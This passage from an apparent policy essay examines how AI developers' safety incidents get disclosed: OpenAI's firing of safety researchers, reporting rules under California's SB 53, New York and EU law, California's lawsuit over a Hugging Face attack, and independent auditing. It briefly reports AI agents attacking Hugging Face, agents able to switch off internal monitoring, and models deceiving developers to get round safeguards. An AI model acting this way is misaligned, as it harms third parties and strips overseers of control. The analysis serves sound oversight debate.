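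**Whistleblowers.** Employees know about problems a company has hidden from its evaluators. But they can lose their jobs for talking, or fear they will. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

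OpenAI said that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it referred to a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but gave no details. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, OpenAI's remaining staff now have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. A written list of what employees may share would help, because an honest employee could then talk freely without guessing what is allowed.

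### What the law already requires

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to disclose certain facts, even if they leave every voluntary agreement they have joined. A voluntary agreement can build on these requirements.

California's SB 53 was the first American law on developers of frontier models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company could therefore make a voluntary promise more binding by writing it into this framework. If Anthropic's framework promised access to METR, for example, Anthropic could break the law by shutting METR out. It could still change the framework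 first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

Companies may prefer to keep their most ambitious promises out of legal documents. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and has a separate, voluntary scaling policy. If a promise appears only in the voluntary policy, California can't enforce it in the same way.

SB 53 also leaves out many incidents that rivals would want to hear about. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round safeguards counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it. Companies report qualifying incidents to a state emergency office, which doesn't have to publish the reports or pass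 them to other developers.

SB 53 protects some of the whistleblowers an agreement would need, but not all. It covers staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, the federal government or someone with authority inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or rival companies.

From January 2027, New York will have similar rules with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires an independent audit. The fines are also too small to deter a company that cares only about money. If disclosing an incident would cost it $20 million in sales, it would do better to hide the incident and pay a $1 million fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

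The EU can impose larger penalties. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model developer's worldwide revenue, and officials can demand documents, examine a model and order a company to withdraw it. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to give officials a safety report on each of their most capable models, generally to use outside evaluators, and to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show its compliance another way. European officials have to protect trade secrets, so rivals don't receive these reports either.

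An agreement could fill some of these gaps with little extra work. A company that has already written an incident report for New York could remove the secrets and send the rest to its rivals the same day. The agreement could also include near misses that the laws don't cover, and let an evaluator check that no reports were missing.

Older laws matter as well. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would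 be only $200,000. OpenAI has more to fear from his requests that the court order it to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could encourage or discourage disclosure. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. That should make other companies more reluctant to refuse to answer. But the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its admission that agents inside the company could switch off monitoring. OpenAI replies that it has been open about its incidents and that the state is singling it out for a problem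 every major lab has found. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that it is safer to publish less. Legislators could reduce this concern by limiting the use of prompt, voluntary reports in court, as aviation regulators do for pilots who report their own mistakes.

### Can companies police themselves?

After signing the accord, President Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Critics think self-policing is the problem. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes create new organisations to answer public worries without solving them. The chemical industry's experience gives the critics some support, because its safety programme, which had no sanctions,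 didn't speed up cuts in pollution.

The companies mostly don't claim that self-regulation is enough. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His November essay proposes a federal law with rules on transparency and on the pace of development. The transparency rules would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The pace rules would keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement and slow development at the frontier. Congress could pass the transparency rules even if it rejected a slowdown. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.

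He defends voluntary measures on the grounds that they can start now and show what a law should require. The accord's signatories also accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their promises into law. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, or by about the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

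thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify them well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. Much would depend on who audited the reports and who chose the auditors.

An experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests how much that choice matters. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit on particles when 59% actually did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

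An AI law could similarly charge each developer a fee and let a regulator assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and some already have ties to the companies. But a regulator could at least make sure that evaluators didn't lose future work for writing critical reports.
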